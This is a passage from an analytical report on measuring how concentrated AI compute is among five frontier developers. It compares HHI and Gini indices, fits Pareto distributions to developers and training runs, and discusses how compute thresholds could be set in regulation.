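| 10 firms: one with 55%, nine with 5% | 0.45 | 3,250 |

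The first market is close to a monopoly and the third has ten competitors, yet they have the same Gini.

Real industries show the same pattern. Nutter reports that Canadian manufacturing industries were generally more concentrated than their US counterparts in mid-twentieth-century data, even though their firms were less unequal in size. Canada's smaller markets had room for fewer firms. In the blockchain network that Lui and Sun studied, the average sub-network had a Gini of 0.98 for staked tokens and an HHI of about 1,400. The five AI developers are far less unequal than the accounts in that network, but more concentrated.

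### Testing the indices

Economists have tried to settle which index to use by listing the properties a good one should have. Hall and Tideman (1967), in *Measures of Concentration*, proposed an early list. They found the top share deficient by their standards, although in practice its results were not very different from the HHI's. Leslie Hannah and John Kay published another list in 1977. Economics Network's *Industry Concentration & the Hannah-Kay Axioms* sets out their seven criteria and treats four as the most important:

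- If the largest firm, the largest two, the largest three and so on always have a bigger combined share in one market than in another, the index should be higher for the first market.
- The index should rise when a larger firm takes sales from a smaller one.
- It should fall when a new firm of below-average size enters.
- It should rise when firms merge.

The merger criterion is the easiest to test. When holders with shares *a* and *b* combine, the HHI loses *a*² + *b*² and gains (*a* + *b*)², a net rise of 2*ab*. It therefore goes up after every merger. The Gini may not, as these invented mergers among the five developers show:

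| | No merger | Meta and SpaceXAI | OpenAI and SpaceXAI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 28.4% | 28.4% | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| Top-two share | 54.3% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| Fewest that pass half | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHI | 2,219 | 2,545 | 2,790 | 3,689 |
| Effective number | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Gini | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.183 | 0.340 |

If Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI merged, the Gini would fall by almost two thirds, because the four remaining developers would be close in size. Of the ten possible two-way mergers among the five, the Gini falls in all four that involve SpaceXAI, the smallest, including a takeover by OpenAI, the largest. Du Pisanie found the same problem with five invented firms. When the two smallest merged, the HHI rose from 2,650 to 2,750, but the Gini fell from 0.320 to 0.175.

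The Gini also fails the entry test. If a sixth developer entered with 200,000 H100e, the HHI would fall to 2,091, as it should, but the Gini would rise to 0.28.

The HHI and the Gini both pass the transfer test, but the top shares fail it in this example. If Anthropic had already taken over Colossus 1's 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and nothing else had changed, the HHI would have risen from 2,219 to 2,347 and the Gini from 0.19 to 0.22. The top share and the top-two share would have stayed the same, because Anthropic would still have been third.

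Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the combined share of the two largest developers fell from 55.0% to 54.3%, while that of the three largest rose from 71.9% to 73.7%. When top shares move in opposite directions like this, the first Hannah-Kay criterion gives no ranking, so which year was more concentrated depends on how much weight you give the largest developers. The HHI rose from 2,195 to 2,219 and the Gini from 0.17 to 0.19, but these changes are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The safest reading is that concentration among the five stayed about the same.

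### Choosing between the indices

The Gini's failures come from leaving out the number of holders, and we can put that number back. Marfels (1971) argued that every sound measure of concentration has a matching measure of inequality. The HHI's partner is the coefficient of variation, as the formula above shows. The Gini's partner is an index that Hall and Tideman proposed, and that the economist Gideon Rosenbluth had also developed:

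$$\text{HTI} = \frac{1}{n(1 - G)}$$

The denominator of this fraction is another effective number. It is 4.1 for the five developers and would fall to 3.7 if Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI merged, so this index correctly shows a rise in concentration. A third effective number, from the entropy index that Marfels preferred, is 4.7. The three formulas weight large and small holders differently, but all give an effective number between four and five for the five developers.

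Hall and Tideman also wanted an index to halve when every holder splits into two equal parts, as the HHI does. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, calls this requirement unrealistic and sees no solid justification for it. He objects to the HHI mainly because its sensitivity varies. In a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, moving five percentage points from a 20% firm to a 30% firm adds 150 points to the HHI. In a market with shares of 70, 15, 10 and 5%, moving five percentage points from the 5% firm to the 70% firm adds 700.

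The HHI climbs faster as the leader pulls away, which may suit someone who worries most about a dominant developer. But this also means that a 100-point rise doesn't always represent the same amount of compute changing hands, which matters for any rule that uses such a figure.

*The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* raises a more basic objection to choosing an index by its formal properties. It argues that an index must be justified by theory or evidence connecting it to how firms compete, and dismisses much of the literature on axioms for that reason. The objection is partly persuasive, because passing the merger test doesn't make the HHI a measure of danger. But the tests are still useful for ruling indices out. An index that can fall when OpenAI buys a rival is a poor choice for a law about concentration, regardless of the evidence on risk.

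The HHI, or its effective number, is the best single measure of compute concentration. The top share is worth reporting beside it because people understand a share immediately. The Gini is worth reporting only with the number of holders.

### Published measures

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published HHI or Gini coefficient for the compute that frontier developers own or use. Epoch AI publishes top shares by owner, such as the hyperscalers' combined share. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips by owner and the gigawatts that developers have contracted for, but it isn't a concentration index.

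The closest long-run series measures concentration among countries. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and finds that the top 5% of countries had 58% of the listed capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. Part of that rise may be because the list now covers 56 countries, many more than in its early years, so the top 5% includes more of them. The list is also a poor guide to AI compute, because companies don't have to submit their data centres to it.

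Other researchers have calculated HHIs for related markets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports about 1,150 for the use of models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many developers' models, and 1,410 for cloud computing. The HHI is only about 490 when calculated from the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025. It is much higher when developers are grouped by country. Chinese organisations released 48% of the models that year and American ones 41%, and those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,000. Counting models gives a small model the same weight as a huge one, so the figure of 490 does not measure the concentration of compute.

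*Economies of Open Intelligence* applies the HHI and the Gini to downloads of open models, which anyone can copy and run. It finds that concentration fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of popularity and don't show how many chips a developer has.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes nearest to an index of compute. It maps the links between organisations that build, supply, fund and use AI. The researchers started with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of deals and partnerships in each month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract records of who had supplied, invested in or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. When they checked 50 of these records by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources they could no longer check and one had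 a single error.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established links between companies and calculated each company's share of them. Several reports of the same kind of link between the same two companies in one month counted once. The part of the network that deals with compute and hardware was the most concentrated they examined:

| | Compute and hardware network | Five developers' compute |
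|---|---|---|
| Holders | 740 | 5 |
| Gini | 0.881 | 0.186 |
| HHI | 540 | 2,219 |
| Effective number | 18.4 | 4.5 |

The first column converts the study's HHI of 0.054 to the 10,000-point scale. Under the HHI formula, an effective number of 18.4 among 740 companies implies a standard deviation about six times the mean, compared with a third of the mean for the five developers. The network is far more unequal, but its HHI is lower because it has so many more members.

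However, the two columns measure different things. Cen and colleagues warn that their shares count business relationships, not market strength, so an order for a few hundred chips and a contract for a whole data centre can each add one link. They expect weighting companies by revenue to show higher concentration. Their data is also most complete for the large model developers they started from, and it leaves out private deals. The effective number of 18.4 therefore describes how business links cluster around companies such as Nvidia, and it doesn't estimate how many companies control compute.

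The choice of index can determine whether concentration appears to be rising or falling. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration across the whole network is rising, because the Gini and the share of the top 10% of companies have both trended upward. But they also report a rising effective number, which means that the HHI has fallen and the network has become less concentrated by that measure. The most likely explanation is that many small companies have joined the network, making it more unequal while spreading the links among more companies.

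## Fitting a Pareto distribution to developers and to training runs

The HHI and the Gini coefficient describe only the holders in the data. A Pareto distribution models how quickly holders become rarer as their size increases. If it fits, its exponent alone determines the share held by any top fraction, even one too small to observe. Pareto had the tax records of whole countries, but frontier AI has only five developers, too few for a reliable fit. There are a few hundred training runs, but they are so top-heavy that the usual formulas don't apply.

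### From the exponent to the shares

A Pareto distribution applies above some smallest size, *x*ₘᵢₙ. The fraction of holders larger than *x* is:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Half of the holders are more than twice the minimum size when the exponent *α* is 1, and a quarter are when it is 2.

To find the share of the top fraction *p*, start with the size a holder needs to belong to it. Setting the formula equal to *p* gives *x*ₚ = *x*ₘᵢₙ *p*^(−1/*α*). Then add up all the sizes above that level and divide by the sum of all sizes. The density of holders at size *x* is *f*(*x*) = *α* *x*ₘᵢₙ^*α* / *x*^(*α*+1), so the share is:

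$$S(p) = \frac{\int_{x_p}^{\infty} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{x_{\min}}^{\infty} x f(x)\,dx} = \left(\frac{x_p}{x_{\min}}\right)^{1-\alpha} = p^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

The Gini coefficient follows from the Lorenz curve. The smallest fraction *u* of holders has whatever the top 1 − *u* does not, so *L*(*u*) = 1 − (1 − *u*)^(1−1/*α*). The area under this curve is (*α* − 1)/(2*α* − 1), which gives:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\alpha - 1}$$

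In an 80/20 split, the top fifth has 80% of the total. Solving 0.2^(1−1/*α*) = 0.8 gives *α* = ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. The same split holds within the top fifth, so the top 4% have 64% of the total. The top 1% still have about 53% (Taleb and Douady, 2014, *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*).

| Exponent *α* | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Gini |
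|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 86% | 0.83 |

Both formulas fail when *α* is 1 or less. At 1, the share formula gives any top fraction, however small, 100% of the total. At 0.8, it gives the top fifth 150%, and the Gini comes out at 1.67 although it cannot exceed 1. The formulas fail because very large holders do not become rare fast enough, so the sum of all sizes has no finite limit and shares of it are undefined.

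No developer can use more chips than exist, so a real distribution with such a low exponent must have a maximum size. Its shares depend on that maximum.

### The Hill estimator and the five developers

If sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of a holder's size relative to the cut-off is 1/*α* on average. The Hill estimator turns this around by averaging the logarithms and taking the inverse:

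$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\left(x_i / x_{\min}\right)}$$

Here *m* is the number of holders above the cut-off. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend an equivalent formula over the older practice of drawing a straight line through a plot with logarithmic scales. They tested both on 10,000 artificial data points with a known exponent of 1.5. Their formula recovered 1.50, while a line through an ordinary histogram gave 0.39, with a margin of error that gave no hint of the problem. (Their own exponents are all higher by one, because they define the exponent from the density.)

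Epoch AI has not published a Pareto fit for the five frontier developers, but its medians for the end of 2025 are enough to calculate one. SpaceXAI is the smallest, so its 615,000 H100e serve as the cut-off. OpenAI had 2.83 times as much, Google DeepMind 2.57, Anthropic 1.93 and Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.62. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 3.13, and 4/3.13 gives an exponent of about 1.28.

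That would put frontier developers close to the 80/20 pattern, but the margin of error is very large. If the sizes are Pareto-distributed, twice the true exponent times the sum of the logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom, so it falls between 2.18 and 17.53 in 95% of cases. Dividing both numbers by 6.26, which is twice the sum of the logarithms, gives an interval for *α* of roughly 0.35 to 2.8. At the top of that range the Gini would be 0.22, and at the bottom the distribution has no finite mean.

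Small changes in method also move the estimate a long way:

| Calculation | Exponent |
|---|---|
| End of 2025, SpaceXAI as the cut-off | 1.28 |
| The same, corrected for small-sample bias | 0.96 |
| End of 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs as the cut-off | 2.50 |
| End of 2024, smallest developer as the cut-off | 2.50 |

Taken at face value, the estimates show the exponent halving in a year when the HHI barely changed. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least about 50 data points for a reliable estimate, ten times the number of developers here.

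A tail is heavy if a few extremely large holders account for much of the total, so evidence of a heavy tail has to come from sizes far above the cut-off. The largest of these developers is less than three times the size of the smallest, so more precise chip counts still wouldn't show how common a developer ten or a hundred times larger would be.

The fitted exponent also implies a Gini of about 0.64, more than three times the measured 0.19. The 0.64 figure is for an infinite population, in which the top 1% of holders have 37% of the total, but a group of five has no top 1%. If the logarithms of the five developers' sizes had the average spacing of five draws from this Pareto distribution, the largest developer would be about five times the size of the smallest, and the Gini would be only 0.33. The drop from 0.64 to 0.33 comes from having so few holders, and it accounts for more than half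 of the gap.

The rest comes from how close the leaders are to each other. At an exponent of 1.28, the largest holder would be at least 1.7 times the size of the second largest in half of all groups. OpenAI's median estimate is 1.1 times Google DeepMind's. A lead that small would occur about one time in nine, so it is weak evidence against a Pareto distribution, and the uncertainty in both estimates makes it weaker.

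### What training runs show

Training runs offer far more data. Kumar and Manning used 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They looked at how each year's training compute was spread over models of different sizes, by calculating the fraction that went to models up to each size. If *M* is the size of the year's largest run, this fraction follows roughly:

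$$F(m) = \left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^{k}$$

The fitted values of *k* are between 0.9 and 1.1, so the fraction of compute used by models up to a given size rises almost in proportion to that size. When *k* is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest run's size together use a tenth of the compute. The other 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, which matches the figure for 2023.

We can convert *k* into a Pareto exponent. If the number of models near size *m* is proportional to *m*^(−*α*−1), the compute they use is proportional to *m* times that, or *m*^(−*α*). Adding this up from the smallest models to size *m* gives a total proportional to *m*^(1−*α*). Comparing the powers gives:

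$$\alpha = 1 - k$$

The exponent for training runs is therefore between −0.1 and 0.1. At zero, models are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, with as many between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP as between 10^24 and 10^25. The models in each band together use ten times as much compute as those in the band below. A negative exponent means that higher bands contain more models than lower ones, which is possible only because the distribution has a maximum size, *M*.

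The database probably makes the exponent look lower than it is, because small models are less likely to be notable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that likely exceed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. It warns that the number of models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. Multiplying the counts in that range by four would raise the exponent to between 0.2 and 0.3. That is still far below 1, so the standard formulas for the top share and the Gini don't apply to training runs.

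### From the largest run to a model count

Kumar and Manning deal with this by modelling the largest run directly. They project the total compute used for training each year and assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of it, a fraction they call the "largest model share". They then divide the total among models according to the curve above and count how many exceed a given threshold.

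A short calculation shows what drives their results. Let *s* be the largest model share, and let *k* equal 1. The number of models larger than some threshold *T* in a year is then:

$$N(T) = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{M}{T}$$

For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, *M*/*T* is always 10, so the count is 2.3/*s* however large that run is. A largest model share of 15% gives about 15 models, close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 14 to 16 a year. A share of 5% gives 46 models and a share of 50% gives about 5, so the count can be far from the median.

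With a fixed threshold, by contrast, the cumulative count speeds up, because ln(*M*/*T*) rises by the same amount every year if the largest run grows by the same factor every year. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the historical trend. With 15 models for every factor of ten, about 210 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and about 130 would exceed 10^26. Both figures fall inside Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148.

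Epoch AI's own forecast, published a month later, uses the historical distribution of model sizes instead of a fitted curve. Its median projection was about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It projected far fewer models near the frontier, with 11 within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, compared with three in the median year since 2010.

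The two forecasts are closer than they look. Epoch AI expects total training compute to be about five times the largest run, so the largest model's share is about 20%, and dividing 2.3 by 0.2 gives 11.5. The forecasts still differ mostly because they assume different shares for the largest run. Epoch AI describes the historical trend in the number of models near the frontier as weak, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

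### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The counts so far are well below the forecasts for fixed thresholds. In May 2026, CSIS reported about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP and three above 10^26. Even if the number above 10^26 tripled to nine by the end of the year, it would be just below Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027, which ran from 10 in its conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one.

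Missing data may explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, but the latest date from around mid-2025. Only nine of the 33 estimates are marked as high-precision. For many of the others, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Another 22 models might belong on the list, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

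The forecasts may also have overestimated how fast training runs would grow. Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

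In 2026 the 10^26 FLOP threshold misses some of the most capable models, because developers have found ways to improve models without larger training runs. SB 53's duty to publish information about each new frontier model doesn't cover them. The usual worry about fixed thresholds is the opposite, and both forecasts predicted that 10^26 FLOP would soon capture an unmanageable number of models.

### Tying a threshold to the largest run

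A threshold set as a fraction of the largest run keeps the number of covered models from growing out of control. Because the exponent is near zero, that number changes slowly as the fraction changes. With a largest model share of 15%, a threshold at a third of the largest run covers 7 models a year, a tenth covers about 15, and a hundredth covers 31. A regulator could choose the fraction according to how many models its staff can examine.

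The weakness of a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run is that a single new run can change it for everyone. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Then xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The threshold would have risen more than ninefold in a day, to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below it. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, including those released later, only six are above the new threshold.

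The excluded models did not become safer when Grok-3 came out. A relative threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the leaders, but it is a poor way to identify models with a particular dangerous ability. Developers would also need the regulator to publish the size of the largest run, which the company that trained it might consider a trade secret.

A rule could limit the jumps by using the average of the three largest runs, or by keeping a model covered for a fixed period after it qualifies. A fixed minimum would stop the threshold from falling too low, and a fixed maximum would stop one very large run from exempting everyone else. With both limits, the rule would again depend partly on absolute amounts of compute.

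### Testing a power law against a lognormal

The Pareto distribution is a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of size. The obvious alternative for training runs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and which arises when many independent factors multiply together. Training compute is a product of the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the developer achieves and how long the run lasts, so a lognormal is at least as natural a guess as a power law.

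Over a limited range the two can look identical. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 points each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on a plot with logarithmic scales, which is the traditional sign of a power law. They propose a test in three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent and the cut-off. For each possible cut-off, fit a power law to the data above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed one. Keep the cut-off with the smallest gap.
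2. Check whether the fit is plausible. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fit each one again and measure its gap. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data, reject the power law. About 2,500 artificial datasets give a result accurate to two decimal places.
3. Compare it with the lognormal. Calculate how probable the data are under each distribution and take the logarithm of the ratio. A positive value favours the power law and a negative one the lognormal, but only if the value is too far from zero to be due to chance.

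Passing the second step does not prove that the data follow a power law. With 100 points or fewer, the test usually failed to reject a power law even when the data came from one of the other two distributions. The comparison in the third step is more useful for a small dataset because it can return "undecided".

Yearly samples of training runs are near the smallest this test can handle. Kumar and Manning's 296 models over seven years average about 42 a year, below the suggested minimum of 50. In one demanding test, choosing the cut-off reliably took about 1,000 points above it. Pooling the years gives a larger sample but mixes models from periods with very different frontiers, so each model's size would first have to be divided by the size of that year's largest model. Epoch AI does something similar for its forecast. It found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution between 2010 and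 2024, but the shape varied so much from year to year that the choice of year could change the predicted counts by a factor of two.

Slight evidence suggests that a power law isn't quite right. A power law has the same exponent at every size, while a lognormal gets steeper towards the top. For the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates, the Hill estimator gives an exponent of 0.96, using 10^25 FLOP as the cut-off. The exponent over Kumar and Manning's whole range is almost zero. But the list mixes several years of growth, and the estimator assumes that sizes have no upper limit, which makes the result too high when they do. These problems may explain more of the difference than the shape of the distribution does.

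The choice of curve matters little for counting models below the largest run, because any curve that fits the past will give similar numbers. It matters much more for predicting how far the next record will exceed the last one. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves that agree within the observed data can lead to enormously different conclusions beyond it.

### Why samples understate heavy tails

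Even if a distribution is Pareto, measuring its concentration directly from a sample gives too low a figure. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and calculated each sample's top 1% share. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, did the same for the Gini coefficient. The table shows the averages.

| Sample size | Share of the top 1% | Gini |
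|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.711 |
| 10,000 | 49% | 0.750 |
| 100,000 | 54% | 0.775 |
| 1 million | 58% | 0.790 |
| 10 million | 59% | 0.802 |
| True value | 66% | 0.833 |

When the exponent is this low, much of the true total belongs to holders so rare that most samples contain none of them. The few samples that do contain one raise the average share of the top group, but not enough to correct for the rest, so the average stays too low. This is because a giant holder adds to the total as well as to the top group, so the share rises more and more slowly toward 100% as the holder's size increases. The bias shrinks as the exponent rises and is weak near 2.

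Fontanari and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent *α* and putting it into the formula 1/(2*α* − 1). In their simulations this removed the bias even with 1,000 data points. At an exponent of 1.2, the direct method needed at least 80 million observations to avoid errors larger than 0.02 as reliably as the formula did with 100. The formula works only if the data follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent above 1, and the exponent for training runs is not above 1. For the five developers it gives the figure of 0.64, which depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

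Uncertainty about the exponent adds to the problem. At an exponent of 1.5, the top 1% have 22% of the total. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, their expected share is 30%, because the lower exponent raises the share by more than the higher one reduces it. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) derives an exact formula for how top shares vary in small samples, which avoids approximations meant for large ones, but the formula still requires a specified distribution.

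This matters for forecasting AI developers' shares, even though Epoch AI's five developers are close to a complete list of the largest US ones and not a random sample. Taleb and Douady compare complete data to an insurer's accounts for a year with few claims, which are accurate but a poor guide to the losses the company could face. Similarly, we can't tell from the shares at the end of 2025 how large a lead one developer might build by 2028.

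A legal threshold usually concerns only the share of compute each developer has now. A regulator should therefore use the measured share, without raising it to allow for hypothetical giant developers. A finding against a company would also be hard to defend in court if it relied on an exponent that could be anywhere between 0.35 and 2.8.

The bias does matter for comparisons over time. Taleb and Douady prove that combining several groups gives a top 1% share at least as high, on average, as the weighted average of the groups' own shares. If Epoch AI's database grows from hundreds of models to thousands, the share of the top 1% could rise even if developers train models the same way. A top share based on a fixed number of holders can instead fall as holders are added. Adding Chinese companies to the five US developers would lower OpenAI's share even if every fleet stayed the same size. Either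 kind of share can show a trend only if the set of holders or models stays comparable from year to year.

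## Checking how far the result depends on small numbers and uncertain data

Most of the HHI of 2,219 for the five frontier developers follows from there being only five of them, and the rest comes from estimates that could be too high by a third or more. The tests below start from Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 and change one thing at a time. Epoch AI publishes the estimates and their intervals, but not the recalculated indices.

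### Limits set by arithmetic

With *n* holders, the HHI cannot fall below 10,000/*n*. Any group of five therefore scores at least 2,000, above the merger guidelines' 1,800 threshold for "highly concentrated", and only a group of six or more can score below that threshold. The five developers would get this label even if they held equal shares, so it mostly reflects the decision to count only five.

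Dividing the HHI by its minimum, the value it would have if all shares were equal, shows how much unequal shares raise it. The five developers' HHI is 1.1 times the minimum for five holders. The whole supply-chain network that Cen and colleagues mapped has 3,677 companies and an HHI of only about 200, but that is 72 times the minimum for that many companies.

The Gini's upper limit of (*n* − 1)/*n* surprises people because textbooks often give the maximum as 1. Bowles and Carlin (2023), in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality*, describe students at University College London who learned that the Gini is 1 when one person owns everything, but could not get that answer in exercises with very small groups. The usual formula gives 0.5 when one of two people owns everything.

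### The small-sample correction

The limit is easier to understand if we calculate the Gini from the gaps between pairs of holders:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\mu n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|$$

Here *μ* is the mean holding. The formula gives the same 0.19 as the Lorenz curve. For five developers it averages the gaps over 25 pairs, but five of these pairs compare a developer with itself, so their gap is always zero. Leaving them out means dividing by *n*(*n* − 1) instead of *n*², which multiplies the Gini by *n*/(*n* − 1), or 5/4 here, and raises it from 0.19 to 0.23.

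This correction is usually made because the Gini comes out too low for small groups. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed this for three common distributions and argued that it holds much more widely. He also found that the bias had often misled economists about trends in industrial concentration. If firms' sizes come from an exponential distribution, whose true Gini is 0.5, the uncorrected Gini will average 0.25 for two firms, 0.40 for five and 0.48 for 25. Inequality therefore appears to rise as firms enter the market, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

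Deltas tested the correction on 101 shipping cartels from the early twentieth century, which had an average of 6.2 firms each, according to Giles (2005) in *The Bias of Inequality Measures in Very Small Samples*. The correction raised the Ginis by 40% on average, and by between 4.3% and 100% for individual cartels. These extremes match the factor *n*/(*n* − 1) for the largest cartels, with 24 firms, and the smallest, with two. After correcting the Gini and controlling for market characteristics, Deltas found that the firms in large cartels were no more unequal than those in small ones.

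The correction is approximate because the formula also divides by the mean, which is uncertain in a small sample. According to Deltas, the remaining bias can go in either direction. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) derives a further adjustment for uncertainty in the mean. Removing bias also doesn't make a single estimate much more reliable. In simulations with two simple distributions, *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) found that a correction brought the average estimate closer to the true value but left the typical error about the same. Fontanari and colleagues showed that heavy tails make the original bias worse.

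The HHI is much less affected. If the five developers were a random sample, the square of their coefficient of variation would be roughly a fifth too low. Correcting it would raise the HHI only to about 2,274, because inequality contributes little to the total. Giles concluded that measures of this kind are instead biased upward, and attributed 78% of the measured inequality among Canada's five largest banks in 2001 to bias. But in his derivation he compares the expected result with perfect equality rather than with the true inequality in the population, so he counts real differences between banks as bias.

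### Does a full count need correcting?

If we only want to describe these five developers, they are the whole population, so there is no sampling bias to remove. The uncorrected 0.19 is then correct, provided the chip estimates are right.

Bowles and Carlin prefer the version with *n*(*n* − 1) even for a full count. They see inequality as a relationship between people, so comparing someone with themselves makes no sense. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, concludes that "there is no uniquely correct Gini coefficient" and describes a choice between two reasonable requirements. The usual version stays the same when two identical groups are pooled. The other version runs from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the group, but it gives the maximum both when one person in two owns everything and when one in two thousand does. It also rates two people, one of whom owns everything, as more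 unequal than a million people of whom two share everything, which Sethi suggests is a reason to doubt it. Bowles and Carlin reply that in a large society with two rich people, almost everyone a person meets is equally poor, so daily life may feel more equal.

The argument about daily life hardly applies to AI developers. The uncorrected Gini is adequate for describing one group of developers at one date, but the corrected Gini is better for comparing groups of different sizes. Anyone reporting a Gini should say which version it is, since readers could otherwise mistake the gap between 0.19 and 0.23 for a change in the market.

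The corrected Gini can still fall when developers merge. If Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI merged, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.09. The correction also assumes random sampling, but Epoch AI chose these developers because they are large. A factor based only on *n* can't account for the smaller developers left out.

### Changing who is counted

Suppose we add 20 small developers with 10,000 H100e each, which together would have 3% of the enlarged total. The HHI would fall slightly, to 2,081, but the Gini would rise from 0.19 to 0.80, because 20 of the 25 developers would now have almost no compute.

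| Group | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers | 2,219 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Plus twenty with 10,000 H100e each | 2,081 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Plus one the size of SpaceXAI | 1,916 | 5.2 | 0.22 |
| Plus two the size of SpaceXAI | 1,679 | 6.0 | 0.23 |
| Without SpaceXAI | 2,617 | 3.8 | 0.12 |

The small-sample correction does not help here because it would raise the Gini from 0.80 to 0.84. The Gini is therefore only as reliable as the rule for leaving out small holders. Cen and colleagues had to set such a rule for their dataset, which shrinks from about 9,700 organisations to about 4,500 when they drop those that appear in fewer than three rows. Removing organisations with very few links would normally lower the Gini a lot and barely affect the HHI.

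The HHI has the opposite weakness. Adding small developers to the group hardly changes it, but leaving out a large one can distort it. Including two more developers the size of SpaceXAI would lower it to below 1,800.

Epoch AI (2026) believes its five developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, so a missing developer is unlikely to be much larger than SpaceXAI. But Epoch AI's definition of the frontier also includes developers that have less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. An HHI for "frontier developers" worldwide that included these developers and the in-house teams at Microsoft and Amazon could be several hundred points below 2,219.

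### Changing the total

The choice of denominator affects the result even more. The five squared shares add up to 325 instead of 2,219 when each share is measured against Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100e running worldwide, which assumes a one-quarter installation lag. The remaining 9.9 million H100e, or 62% of the total, went to users whose compute Epoch AI has not estimated individually.

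*Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, keeps such a remainder in the total, so that every named share is correct, but does not square it. This in effect assumes that the remainder is split among very many tiny holders, so the result is a lower bound. Leaving the remainder out of the total would inflate every named share, and squaring it as a single share would treat thousands of separate users as one.

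An upper bound requires a limit on how large any unnamed user could be. If the remainder is *R* percent of the total and no user in it has more than *c* percent, then:

$$\sum_{\text{named}} s_i^2 \;\le\; \text{HHI} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{named}} s_i^2 + Rc$$

The formula works because each unnamed user's squared share is at most *c* times its share, and those shares add up to *R*. If no unnamed user is larger than SpaceXAI, which has 3.8% of the world total, the unnamed users together add at most 237 points, and the HHI for all users is between about 325 and 560.

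The assumption about SpaceXAI may be wrong. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta's core business, mainly systems that choose which posts and ads to show, used about 830,000 H100e. Google's internal work outside Google DeepMind used about 735,000. The range becomes 370 to 570 if we count these as two more users, or 530 to 725 if we combine each with its parent company's AI lab.

The broad conclusion would still hold if some unnamed users were as large as OpenAI, because the HHI for the world's operational compute would stay below 1,000. A longer installation lag would reduce the world total to 12 million H100e and raise the original HHI range to about 580 to 820. It would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta.

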